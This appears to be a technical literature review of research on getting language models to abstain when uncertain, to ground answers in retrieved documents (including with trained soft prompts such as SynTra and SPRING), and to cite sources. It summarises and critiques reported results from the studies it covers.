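*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asks the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" inserted at a random place among the options. The system shows the answer if the model picks the same one both times, and abstains if the answer changes, whether to "I don't know" or to another option.

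The experiment used four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and 100 questions from each of four datasets. Its main measure, composite risk, is the share of questions the system answered wrongly plus the share on which it abstained although the original answer was right.

| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers lost | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 40.3% | 0% | 40.3% |
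| "I don't know" option only | 38.0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 32.6% | 0% | 32.6% |
| Second Guess | 20.1% | 9.3% | 29.4% |

Second Guess removed about two wrong answers for every right one it lost, but almost none of this came from models choosing "I don't know". On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, Qwen3-4B changed 21 of its wrong answers to another option and only two to "I don't know". Adding the "I don't know" option worked mainly as a small change to the question that exposed unstable answers.

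The added option may not need to be "I don't know". Inserting it also shifts the position of other options, and none of the baselines asks the question twice without it, so the gain could come partly from repetition or reordering. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide older support for repetition in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, where they found that agreement among ten sampled answers was a better guide to when to abstain than asking the model to verify its answer.

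The method helps most where models do badly. Composite risk fell by more than 25 points for Llama 3.1 8B on SuperGPQA, where its accuracy was about 32%. It did not fall for Qwen on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was about 85%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal did not let the models reason before answering, which probably made the answers less stable than in normal use.

### Stating what a wrong answer costs

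Neither the plain line nor the extra option specifies how sure a model should be before it answers. A scoring rule does. Suppose a right answer earns $a$ points, a wrong one loses $k$, and abstaining earns $c$. With probability $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$ap - k(1-p) > c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{k+c}{a+k}$$

With $a=1$ and $c=0$, the formula reduces to the earlier threshold, $k/(1+k)$, which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 90% for 9 and about 99% for 100. A developer can get the same thresholds without penalties by awarding zero points for wrong answers and $t$ points for abstaining, since the formula then reduces to $p > t$.

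Kalai and colleagues propose writing such a rule into benchmark questions, and it helped the four leading models they tested on SimpleQA. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, with smaller gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below the zero it would have earned by never answering.

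Other tests found that models barely changed how often they abstained when the penalty for wrong answers changed. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that wrong answers carried penalties from 1 to 100 on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also found nearly flat abstention rates, even after they instructed the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer.

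The type of question may explain some of the difference. SimpleQA questions cover isolated facts, while the other two studies used mostly exam and reasoning problems, where a model can always reason its way to some answer. For example, GPT-5 mini declined 71% of PopQA questions after one plain sentence of instruction, but Wang and colleagues found that it mostly kept answering very hard exam questions under penalties of 10 or more.

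The kind of incentive also seems to matter more than its size. In the I-CALM experiments, a version of the prompt without the principles offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, and 41.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 increases the confidence needed to justify answering from 70% to over 99%, but the error rate stayed about the same, at 42.5%. Raising the abstention reward to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. With that reward the model should have abstained every time, since a right answer earned only 1 point, but it still answered 68% of the questions it would have got right.

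Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran the most careful test of whether models respond to the number itself. The main experiment used 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Each prompt stated the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues at some threshold, with or without a further line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The average abstention rates on 500 questions were:

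| Prompt | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Adding the extra line changed abstention by about 70 points, while changing the threshold had little effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at a 90% threshold than at a 50% one. They were also inconsistent, sometimes declining a question at one threshold and then answering it at a stricter one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for one model.

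At 93%, abstention had little room to rise. But the line also had little effect on four other open models, which abstained on only 38 to 66% of questions with it, a rise of at most 3.4 points. Other wording changes had larger effects. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and replacing the rule with simple permission to say "I don't know" produced 55%. Moon also cites Kim and Jung's *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which used questions with the correct option removed and found that an instruction to abstain mattered more than the size of the penalty. However, the penalties were mild. A right answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 0.5 to 2, which implies thresholds of only 11 to 33%.

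A model might ignore the threshold because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. Moon tested this with a prompt that showed the model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but its abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points. Better confidence estimates would therefore not be enough to make these models follow a written rule.

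The alternative is for ordinary code, rather than the model, to decide whether to abstain. Moon asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was true, then rescaled the probability it assigned to "True" using questions with known answers. The code showed the answer only if the rescaled probability exceeded the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered, written rule with "I abstain" line | Accuracy | Answered, threshold applied by code | Accuracy |
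|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

Coverage now falls as the threshold rises, as it should. The system clearly outscored the written rule only at the 50% threshold, and that gain depended on suitable calibration data. After rescaling on TriviaQA, the system answered too many of the more obscure PopQA questions and scored worse at 75% than if it had always abstained. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit on hard exam questions. Applying the threshold to the models' stated confidence improved the scores of all ten models they list, but every score stayed below zero because the stated confidence was far too high.

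Training can make a model more cautious, but it does not guarantee that the model will follow a stated threshold. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics problems with penalties built into the reward, and wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% at the strictest setting they used. They needed a separate model for each penalty, because a model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly. Moon trained a LoRA adapter to follow two stated thresholds. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered 1% of questions. Adding a later line that asked for a reply of a few words raised this to over 93%. Later text can evidently undo trained abstention, and soft prompts should be tested the same way because they also share the input with whatever a user types.

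### "Use only the context"

Retrieval systems search for documents and pass them to the model with the question. They usually instruct the model to answer from those documents and to decline if the answer isn't there. This rule may be easier to follow, since the model can check the supplied text instead of estimating what it learned in training.

Strong models are good at following instructions to abstain when no evidence is present. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a test with 100 questions and no accompanying documents. Told to abstain without evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62% of the questions. That test can't measure needless abstention. On a separate test that included answerable questions, both GPT-4o models declined 10% of the answerable ones.

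Real retrieval is harder because the documents usually look relevant. *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nunepalli, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 nano on 200 questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The prompt told the model to "Use ONLY the information in CONTEXT" and otherwise to say "I don't know". With five retrieved passages, accuracy was 30% and the model refused 28.5% of the questions, so at least 41.5% of its replies were answers marked wrong. Some of these may have been acceptable, since the prompt asked for a short sentence but the scoring required an exact match with the reference answer.

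Nunepalli also ran a permissive prompt that merely told the model to answer using the context, but doesn't report its accuracy or refusal rate separately, so it is unclear how much the word "only" contributed. The word is also ambiguous, since it could be read as forbidding arithmetic or obvious inferences. The prompt in Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues' *RefusalBench* (2025) explicitly allows both if they rest entirely on the supplied passages, and has the model give a code for the reason behind each refusal.

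Scoring by answer string also does not measure whether the model follows the instruction. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which language models have usually seen in training. A model that ignored the passages and answered from memory would get full credit whenever it remembered correctly.

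## Training a prompt to keep answers within the supplied documents

Training a soft prompt for grounding requires scoring grounding at every training step. People are too slow for this, and using a strong language model as the judge is too expensive. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by training on an artificial task that a short program can check, then testing whether the benefit carried over to real documents. Their method, SynTra, is probably still the most direct test of a trained prompt for grounding.

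### Learning from lists of names

In the artificial task, the model receives 100 random names and must return the first five whose first name starts with a given letter, in the order they appear. Each question has one correct answer, and any name that isn't on the list is made up. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 examples and used two open 13-billion-parameter chat models, Orca and Vicuna. Before training, both models gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time and used only names from the list less than 17% of the time.

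Jones and colleagues appended ten trained vectors (51,200 numbers in total) to the system message, the standing text that comes before a user's request. They call this prefix tuning, but it is a soft prompt because the vectors enter only at the input layer. The system message also contained a written instruction to answer "using only the provided context". Every condition included this instruction, even the untrained baseline, so any improvement was beyond what the instruction achieved alone.

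A prompt trained only on names might pick up habits that suit lists and spoil other kinds of output. No correct answer in the names task contains a line break, for example, so the prompt could learn to avoid line breaks everywhere. As a safeguard, Jones and colleagues added 50,000 prompts built from SQuAD passages and penalised the model for departing from its original output on them. The combined loss is

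$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{names}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{names}}$ is the usual loss on the correct list, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far the model's word probabilities on the SQuAD prompts have moved from the original ones. Training used $\alpha = 0.5$ and 50,000 examples of each kind. The reference term rewards matching the original model even where that model misreports a passage, so it doesn't teach grounding.

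### Results on real documents

The tests covered 1,000 search questions with ten retrieved passages each, 852 questions about meeting transcripts, and 207 doctor-patient conversations that the model had to turn into clinical reports. GPT-4 checked every answer against the supplied text, and an answer with even one unsupported detail counted as ungrounded. The table gives the percentage of ungrounded answers.

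| Model | Trained part | Training data | Search | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | None | None | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca | Soft prompt | Names | 9.9 | 16.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 |
| Orca | Soft prompt | Names and reference | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca | All weights | Names and reference | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna | None | None | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
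| Vicuna | Soft prompt | Names | 26.2 | 35.7 | 83.1 | 48.3 |
| Vicuna | Soft prompt | Names and reference | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna | All weights | Names and reference | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

With the reference data included, the soft prompt lowered the average rate for both models, but the averages make the effect look broader than it was. Clinical reports account for about four-fifths of the drop in Orca's average, which gives those 207 reports as much weight as the 1,000 search questions. When all 2,059 answers are pooled, Orca's rate falls from about 18.1% to 14.5%, and Vicuna's only from 30.8% to 30.0%. Vicuna got slightly worse on meetings. Of the six changes, only Orca's on clinical reports exceeds two standard errors, if the answers before and after training are treated as independent samples.

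The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. Jones and colleagues first tried a published judging prompt, which flagged under 3% of answers, far fewer than they thought it should have. They replaced it with a stricter proprietary one, so other researchers can't reproduce the rates exactly. Comparisons between conditions should be more reliable, because the same judge scored all of them.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by saying less. To check for this, Jones and colleagues compared the answers with human-written ones. On search questions, Orca's overlap score (ROUGE-L) rose from 25.3 to 29.7 and Vicuna's from 22.1 to 23.8, while scores on the meeting task hardly changed. They also used medical software to count items such as drugs, symptoms and quantities in the clinical reports. Orca's reports contained 19% fewer items that were absent from the conversation, but only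 1% fewer items that were present in it. For Vicuna the reductions were 32% and 15%, so some of its improvement probably came from leaving out information.

### The comparison with full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning beat the soft prompt on the names task but raised Orca's average rate of ungrounded answers on real documents. Jones and colleagues suspect that full fine-tuning picked up more of the task's incidental features. As evidence, they report that training on names alone cut the newline rate in Orca's clinical reports from 88% to 17% with full fine-tuning, but left it at 87% with the soft prompt.

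Line breaks can't explain much of the difference. Adding reference data brought the fully fine-tuned model's newline rate back up to 78%, but GPT-4 still judged 47% of its clinical reports ungrounded. With the soft prompt, the same data cut Orca's ungrounded rate from 44.8% to 28.6%, while the newline rate barely changed. Some other feature may be responsible, but the experiments don't identify one.

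The comparison's setup also favoured the soft prompt, because Jones and colleagues chose its length and learning rate by testing Orca on separate search questions but copied the fine-tuning settings from Vicuna's developers. On Vicuna, full fine-tuning did better than the soft prompt on two of the three tasks. The count of medical items also favours full fine-tuning, unlike GPT-4's verdict. Unsupported items made up about 37% of all items in Orca's original clinical reports, 32% with the soft prompt and 29% after full fine-tuning. The two measures can disagree because GPT-4's rate counts a report with one unsupported detail the same as a report with ten.

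Training the weights can improve grounding when the examples are better suited to it. In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization* (2025), human raters judged 87.5% of a 13-billion-parameter model's answers fully faithful after special training, against 76.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The special training used unfaithful answers as negative examples, produced by switching off attention heads that help a model copy from its context.

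In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) kept SynTra's idea of artificial examples that can be checked, but made them much more varied. They built 10,000 short questions from a database of facts and had GPT-4o write the accompanying passages. Some questions require several steps of reasoning, and some passages contradict common knowledge. The researchers then trained all the model's weights by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying a fixed answer to imitate.

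When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, the models started copying phrases from the passage and lost the ability to write long answers. The researchers therefore added a second reward. To compute it, they replace the passage with the model's own long answer and check whether the model can still give the correct short answer. A long answer with the right fact and several invented facts could pass this check. Even so, Si and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B's overall score across 11 tasks improved by 22.6%.

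Neither of these later studies trained a soft prompt on the same examples. SynTra therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that what Orca learned from lists of names carried over better when training adjusted ten vectors than when it adjusted all the model's weights.

### Putting the vectors after the passages

SynTra's vectors come before the documents, so they can't depend on what the documents contain. SPRING, introduced by Zhu, Huang and colleagues in *One Token Can Help!* (2025), places its trained vectors between the retrieved passages and the question. Each vector can attend to the passages in the first layer, so its keys and values depend on them from the second layer on. The question and answer come later, so they can attend to both the passages and the vectors' summary of them.

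Zhu and colleagues trained 50 vectors for the open model Mistral 7B Instruct on a mixture of eight question-answering datasets with passages from a search system. They compared three positions for the vectors on those eight datasets and on PopQA, which they had not used in training.

| Prompt | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction after the passages | 25.7% | 57.7 |
| Trained vectors before the passages | 6.5% | 41.0 |
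| Trained vectors between passages and question | 34.4% | 65.0 |
| Trained vectors after the question | 33.8% | 64.0 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first position to the vectors being unable to adapt to the passages. That may be part of the reason, but vectors at the front did far worse than an ordinary written instruction, even though vectors before the documents helped Orca in SynTra. Training may have failed, as it often did in He's experiments. The baseline also had only 0.2 million trained parameters, which matches 50 vectors at the input layer, so the comparison is weak evidence about prefix tuning at every layer.

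A developer with little room in the input can drop vectors from the end of the trained prompt without retraining. This works because, for each training example, Zhu and colleagues picked a random number $k$ up to 50 and used only the first $k$ vectors. The first vector therefore appeared in every example and had to be useful alone, while later ones were trained to add to those before them. A single vector was enough to beat the written instruction on Mistral, though Llama 2 7B Chat needed three.

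The main results cover 12 datasets, four of which were not used in training. The last column shows the model's results when it answered without any passages.

| Method | Trained numbers | Exact match with passages | Exact match without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0 | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| LoRA adapter | 4 million | 30.8% | 0.02% |
| SPRING | 0.2 million | 28.4% | 16.3% |

SPRING came close to LoRA with a twentieth as many trained parameters. It scored 8.6 points higher than the written instruction, which Zhu and colleagues report as a 43% relative improvement. However, the trained vectors also added 3.7 points when no passages were supplied, so perhaps two-fifths of the gain was unrelated to using documents. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected format. On the base version of Mistral, which had not been trained to follow instructions, exact match across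 nine datasets rose from 0.02% with the written instruction to 37.4% with SPRING.

These scores also give credit for answers from memory, and SPRING's training may have encouraged such answers. Zhu and colleagues trained the model to produce the reference answer no matter which passages the search system returned. When the search missed the relevant passage, this trained the model to give an answer that the documents didn't support.

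The SPRING paper also argues that soft prompts do less damage to a model's other abilities than LoRA does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original model scored 31.9%, and the same model with a LoRA adapter attached scored 17.3%. Removing SPRING's vectors restores the original model, but a developer can usually detach a LoRA adapter too, so the practical advantage is smaller than these figures suggest.

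### A prefix in place of documents

In *KnowPrefix-Tuning*, Bai, Yan and colleagues (2023) tried to do without documents at answer time. They first trained a prefix so that a frozen model would generate the Wikipedia passage a person had consulted during a conversation. They then froze that prefix and trained a second one to produce the reply. On conversations about new topics, replies from BART, a small language model, scored 14.9 for word overlap with the passage with both prefixes, compared with 13.8 after full fine-tuning and 13.4 with an ordinary prefix.

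Overlap of this kind is weak evidence of accuracy. In one example, the model generates the claim that a pharmacist named Charles Alderton created Mountain Dew in 1953. Alderton actually invented Dr Pepper in the 1880s. The system supplies no document for the model to cite or for a reader to check the answer against.

### Vectors computed for each document

Recent work has moved towards soft prompts that change with the documents. A search system usually turns the question and each document into numerical vectors to compare them, but passes only the document's text to the language model. In *ShiftRAG*, Ko, Jeong and Kim (2026) trained a small network to convert each pair of question and document vectors into five soft-prompt vectors, which they place after the question. They tested it with Gemma 2 9B on three datasets whose questions require facts from several documents. The table gives the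 percentage of exact matches.

| Added to the model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.2 | 44.0 | 19.7 |
| LoRA adapter | 52.3 | 46.3 | 24.5 |
| Computed vectors | 53.0 | 47.2 | 26.5 |
| Both | 56.1 | 50.8 | 30.5 |

The vectors helped slightly more than the adapter, and the two worked best together. Placing the vectors after the question scored only 0.3 to 1.7 points higher than placing them where SPRING does, which suggests that their exact position matters little as long as they follow the documents. Ko and colleagues also tried stating each document's relevance score in words, which reached 26.5% on MuSiQue, four points below the full system. But the text gave only that score, while the vectors drew on everything the search system had computed about the document, so the comparison doesn't show that vectors convey the same information better than text.

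The full system was also less confident when it was wrong. The average probability of the model's top word fell from 90% to 51% in wrong answers, but only from 92% to 83% in right ones. A system that abstains could use that gap, but Ko and colleagues didn't test one.

The experiments also included Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, which are much larger than the models in most soft-prompt experiments. Removing the vectors at answer time lowered exact match on MuSiQue from 34.1% to 31.2% for Gemma and from 36.6% to 32.9% for Qwen. Both models had adapters trained to work with the vectors, so these drops may overstate the vectors' value.

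### Documents that contradict the model's memory

A more direct test of grounding gives the model a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with altered science and medical passages. In one, a petrol engine turns its fuel into nuclear energy, and the model passes if its answer matches the passage. The method, which is not a soft prompt, gives the documents a separate attention computation in every layer of a frozen model, and 3 to 7 million trained parameters control how much of the result enters the model. The documents therefore don't compete with the rest of the input for attention. Wang and colleagues blamed the same competition for prefix tuning's weakness.

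With this method, Qwen3-14B followed the altered science passages 84% of the time, compared with 19% when the passage was part of the prompt. But on news questions with correct passages, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 88.4%. The method also failed on some models. Llama 3.1 8B followed altered medical passages 28% of the time, down from 45%. The comparison also favored the new method, because Yu and colleagues compressed the ordinary prompt's passages to 64 tokens but allowed their own method up to 256.

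The most useful result for training a soft prompt comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B first on ordinary news questions and then added altered passages. The model followed only 2.4% of altered science passages after the first stage and 40.2% after the second. When a document agrees with the model's memory, reading and remembering lead to the same answer, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. SPRING's ordinary trivia questions probably have this weakness, but SynTra's random lists of names don't, because a model can't have memorised them.

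### Grounded answers without citations

A well-grounded answer can still leave readers to find the evidence themselves. In SynTra, GPT-4 checks each search answer against all ten passages together, so an answer can pass without saying that one fact came from the third passage and another from the seventh.

None of these training methods rewards a model for naming the right passage, and SPRING's may discourage it. Zhu and colleagues set the vectors' starting values from an instruction ending "Only return the answer without any other words", and most of the answers they trained on are a few words long. The names task would be easier to adapt, because numbering the list and asking for each name's number would add simple citations that a program could still check. Jones and colleagues did not try this.

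## Training a model to cite its sources

Literature searches, which weren't exhaustive, have found no study that trains a soft prompt or prefix to make a model cite sources, though one may exist. The closest experiments train LoRA adapters or simply ask a model to cite, and they give some idea of which parts of the task a short trained prompt could do.

### How citations are scored

Several of these experiments use ALCE (Automatic LLM Citation Evaluation), a 2023 benchmark in which a model answers questions from supplied passages and puts passage numbers after its statements. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations taken together, and citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Here is an invented answer of three sentences and four citations, written from five passages.

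| Sentence | Passages cited | What they support | Fully supported | Useful citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 4 | Passage 1 supports all of it, passage 4 none | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | Each supports a different half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| Third | None | Passage 5 would have supported it | No | None given |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. Their harmonic mean, called F1, is 71%. Citing passage 5 after the third sentence would raise recall to 100% and precision to 80%. Citing all five passages after every sentence would also give 100% recall, but only 4 of the 15 citations would be useful, so precision would fall to 27%.

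ALCE uses a language model to judge whether the cited passages support each statement. *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) compared a similar judge with human raters. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.97 across whole systems, but at only 0.59 to 0.80 on individual questions. Such a judge is therefore good enough for ranking systems, but it would give noisy feedback for training a prompt, which requires a judgment on each answer.

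### The marker, the moment and the passage

A prompt trained for citation would have to make the model write citation markers in the right format, recognise when a claim needs a source, and pick the passage that supports it. The usual next-token loss probably teaches the format much more easily than the choice of passage. This is an inference from how the loss works, not an experimental result.

Suppose an answer has 60 tokens of text and three markers, each with an opening bracket, a number and a closing bracket. Only 3 of the 69 tokens identify a passage. If the untrained model gives an opening bracket a probability of 1%, the loss on that token is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$, and learning the format removes nearly all of it. Guessing blindly among five passages gives a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ per number, so learning to choose correctly can reduce the loss by at most that much. The bracket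 is also the same in every example, which suits a prompt that doesn't change between questions. The correct number depends on the question and the order of the documents, so the prompt can't store it and has to make the model compare its statement with the passages.

A prompt could also lower the loss without any such comparison. Search systems usually put the best passage first, so a prompt that favoured citing passage 1 would often be right. Shuffling the passages during training would remove that shortcut. Learning when to cite has a similar problem. If every sentence in the training examples ends with a citation, a prompt that makes the model add one after every full stop fits them perfectly, and the model would presumably add one after "I don't know" as well.

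None of this matters much if the frozen model can already match statements to passages, because the prompt then only has to elicit that skill. Tests of written instructions show to what extent models already have it.

### Asking a model to cite

In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) gave 18 models a written instruction to cite, three worked examples and about 20 documents per question. They knew in advance which documents held the evidence, so they needed no judge. Their main score is recall on the questions the model answered correctly, since no document can support a wrong answer. The table gives this score, in percent, for five of the models.

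| Model | One document, answer stated | One document, answer implied | Chain of 2 to 4 documents | Several news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6 | 99.3 | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.6 | 99.8 | 68.0 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |

When one document was enough to answer a question, every model with at least 3 billion parameters cited it at least 95% of the time, which leaves a soft prompt almost nothing to improve. The models did worse when an answer drew on several documents, mostly because they cited too few. They usually cited the document that contained the final answer but often omitted the ones that led to it. One example question was when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A complete answer cites both the document that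 names Kinshasa as the capital and the one that gives the date of a coup there.

Models that came closer to the right number of citations also tended to have lower precision. A prompt trained to correct under-citing merely by making a model cite more could therefore add irrelevant documents along with the missing ones.

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to read citations from the model's attention, scoring each document by how strongly selected attention heads linked the answer to it. One version needed only 150 examples to choose 16 heads in a model of up to 8 billion parameters. On questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports, it beat the written citations by at least 5 percentage points for all six models tested. They take this as a sign that models encode more about their sources than their written citations show.

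Some of the attention method's gain may come simply from citing more documents, because it always returns a fixed number while a model can cite fewer. Attention also did worst on the early documents in a chain, which models most often fail to cite. An ordinary search tool given the question and the correct answer found those documents more reliably. Any hidden record a model has of its sources therefore seems to be weakest for the early documents, where a trained prompt would need it most.

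### Adding citations to a finished answer

A separate model can add citations after the answer is complete. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes five LoRA adapters that IBM released for its open model Granite 3.2 8B. One adds citations, and the others rewrite questions for the search system, estimate certainty, flag hallucinations and judge whether the documents can answer a question.

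The citation adapter receives the documents and the answer with every sentence numbered, and lists the document sentences that support each sentence of the answer. IBM trained it on synthetic conversations with generated citations. To test it, Danilevsky and colleagues had two much larger models write answers with citations, then removed the citations and had the adapter add its own. The questions came from the part of ALCE that requires long explanations, and the passages were already known to be relevant.

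| Answers written by | Citations chosen by | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | 61.4% | 58.1% | 59.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Granite 8B with adapter | 54.8% | 65.9% | 59.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Mixtral 8x22B | 62.2% | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Granite 8B with adapter | 54.3% | 69.5% | 61.0% |

The small model roughly matched the large ones, with fewer but more accurate citations. Its advantage was much larger on LongBench-Cite, which requires models to cite particular spans in long documents. Its F1 there was higher than Llama's on all four tasks, by 13 points (75.4 against 62.0) to 36 points (62.0 against 26.1). But Danilevsky and colleagues didn't test Granite without the adapter, so the good results could come from the training or from handling citation as a separate job. Only the first would be evidence that training a few parameters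 can teach a model to cite.

Readers also can't tell from citations whether the question should have been answered at all. Danilevsky and colleagues note that one adapter could classify a question as unanswerable while another produces many citations for the answer. On a test of conversations with five retrieved passages, Granite identified 8% of the unanswerable questions without an adapter and 37% with the answerability adapter, but the share of answerable questions it classified as answerable fell from 97% to 88%.

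*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing while writing with citing afterwards, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B. It recommends citing afterwards for high-stakes work because this gives higher coverage (more of the correct citations appear in the answer). The paper scores citations against a list of correct ones rather than checking whether each passage supports its statement, so its numbers aren't comparable with IBM's. The closest comparison is between the two versions that used a search system.

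| Dataset | F1, citing while writing | F1, citing afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four datasets but lower F1 on three of them. Coverage is hard to interpret because Saxena and colleagues define it in almost the same way as recall, yet on ALCE the version that cites afterwards has 62% coverage and 28% recall.

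The paper's simplest tests used only written instructions. The model reached an F1 of 13% on ALCE when told to answer from numbered sentences and tag every factual claim. When told to answer and then insert citations, it reached 88% with perfect precision, although that version had no search system. The 88% score is more than twice that of any other method on the dataset and conflicts with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most. It may well be an artefact of the scoring.

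In 2022, before these systems, Bohnet and colleagues at Google compared the two orders by having human raters check whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported each answer. A system that found a passage first and answered from it passed 70% of the time, although the model that read the passage had only 3 billion parameters. The rate was 58% when the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM answered from memory and a search tool then looked for support, and 52% when they fine-tuned PaLM to write an answer and a Wikipedia address together. These experiments used example-based prompting and fine-tuning, with no soft prompts or prefixes. Citing afterwards was also harder than in IBM's experiments, because PaLM had answered without seeing any documents and the search tool had to find a supporting paragraph in the whole of Wikipedia.

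### Separate losses for when and what to cite

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, train the decision to cite and the choice of passage separately. They replace each bracketed number with a single marker token. Its embedding is the average of the embeddings of the words in the passage it refers to, so the marker carries some of the passage's meaning. At each position in the answer, a small classifier decides whether an ordinary word or a citation belongs there. If it is a citation, the model compares its current activation vector $h$ with every passage:

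$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(C\,(W_c h + b)\bigr)$$

Each row of $C$ is one passage's average embedding, $W_c$ and $b$ are trained, and $p$ gives the probability of citing each passage. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{which}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{when}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The last term encourages later words to attend to earlier markers. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with a LoRA adapter and these additions, and averaged the results over ALCE's three datasets.

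| Method | Citation F1 | Answer correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction to cite | 35.3% | 22.1% |
| Written instruction, passages cut to short extracts | 48.5% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary LoRA training on synthetic examples | 32.8% | 22.1% |
| Front, an earlier training method | 50.3% | 20.7% |
| C2-Cite, on the same synthetic examples | 53.2% | 24.3% |

Yu and colleagues emphasise a 5.8% relative improvement over Front, or 2.9 points. The comparison with ordinary training is more informative. When trained on the same examples with the usual loss, the model cited slightly worse than when it was simply asked to cite, and two less refined versions of the examples gave only 19.7% and 25.6%. This fits the argument that next-token training is slow to teach a model which passage to cite. The examples may also be partly responsible, since their quality clearly mattered and they were about science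 while the test questions were general.

Most of C2-Cite's gain came from the marker embeddings. When Yu and colleagues replaced them with ordinary embeddings, average F1 fell to 37.8%, only 5 points above the score from ordinary training. Removing the attention term reduced F1 to 46.6%. The separate losses may therefore achieve little unless the markers also carry information about the passages.

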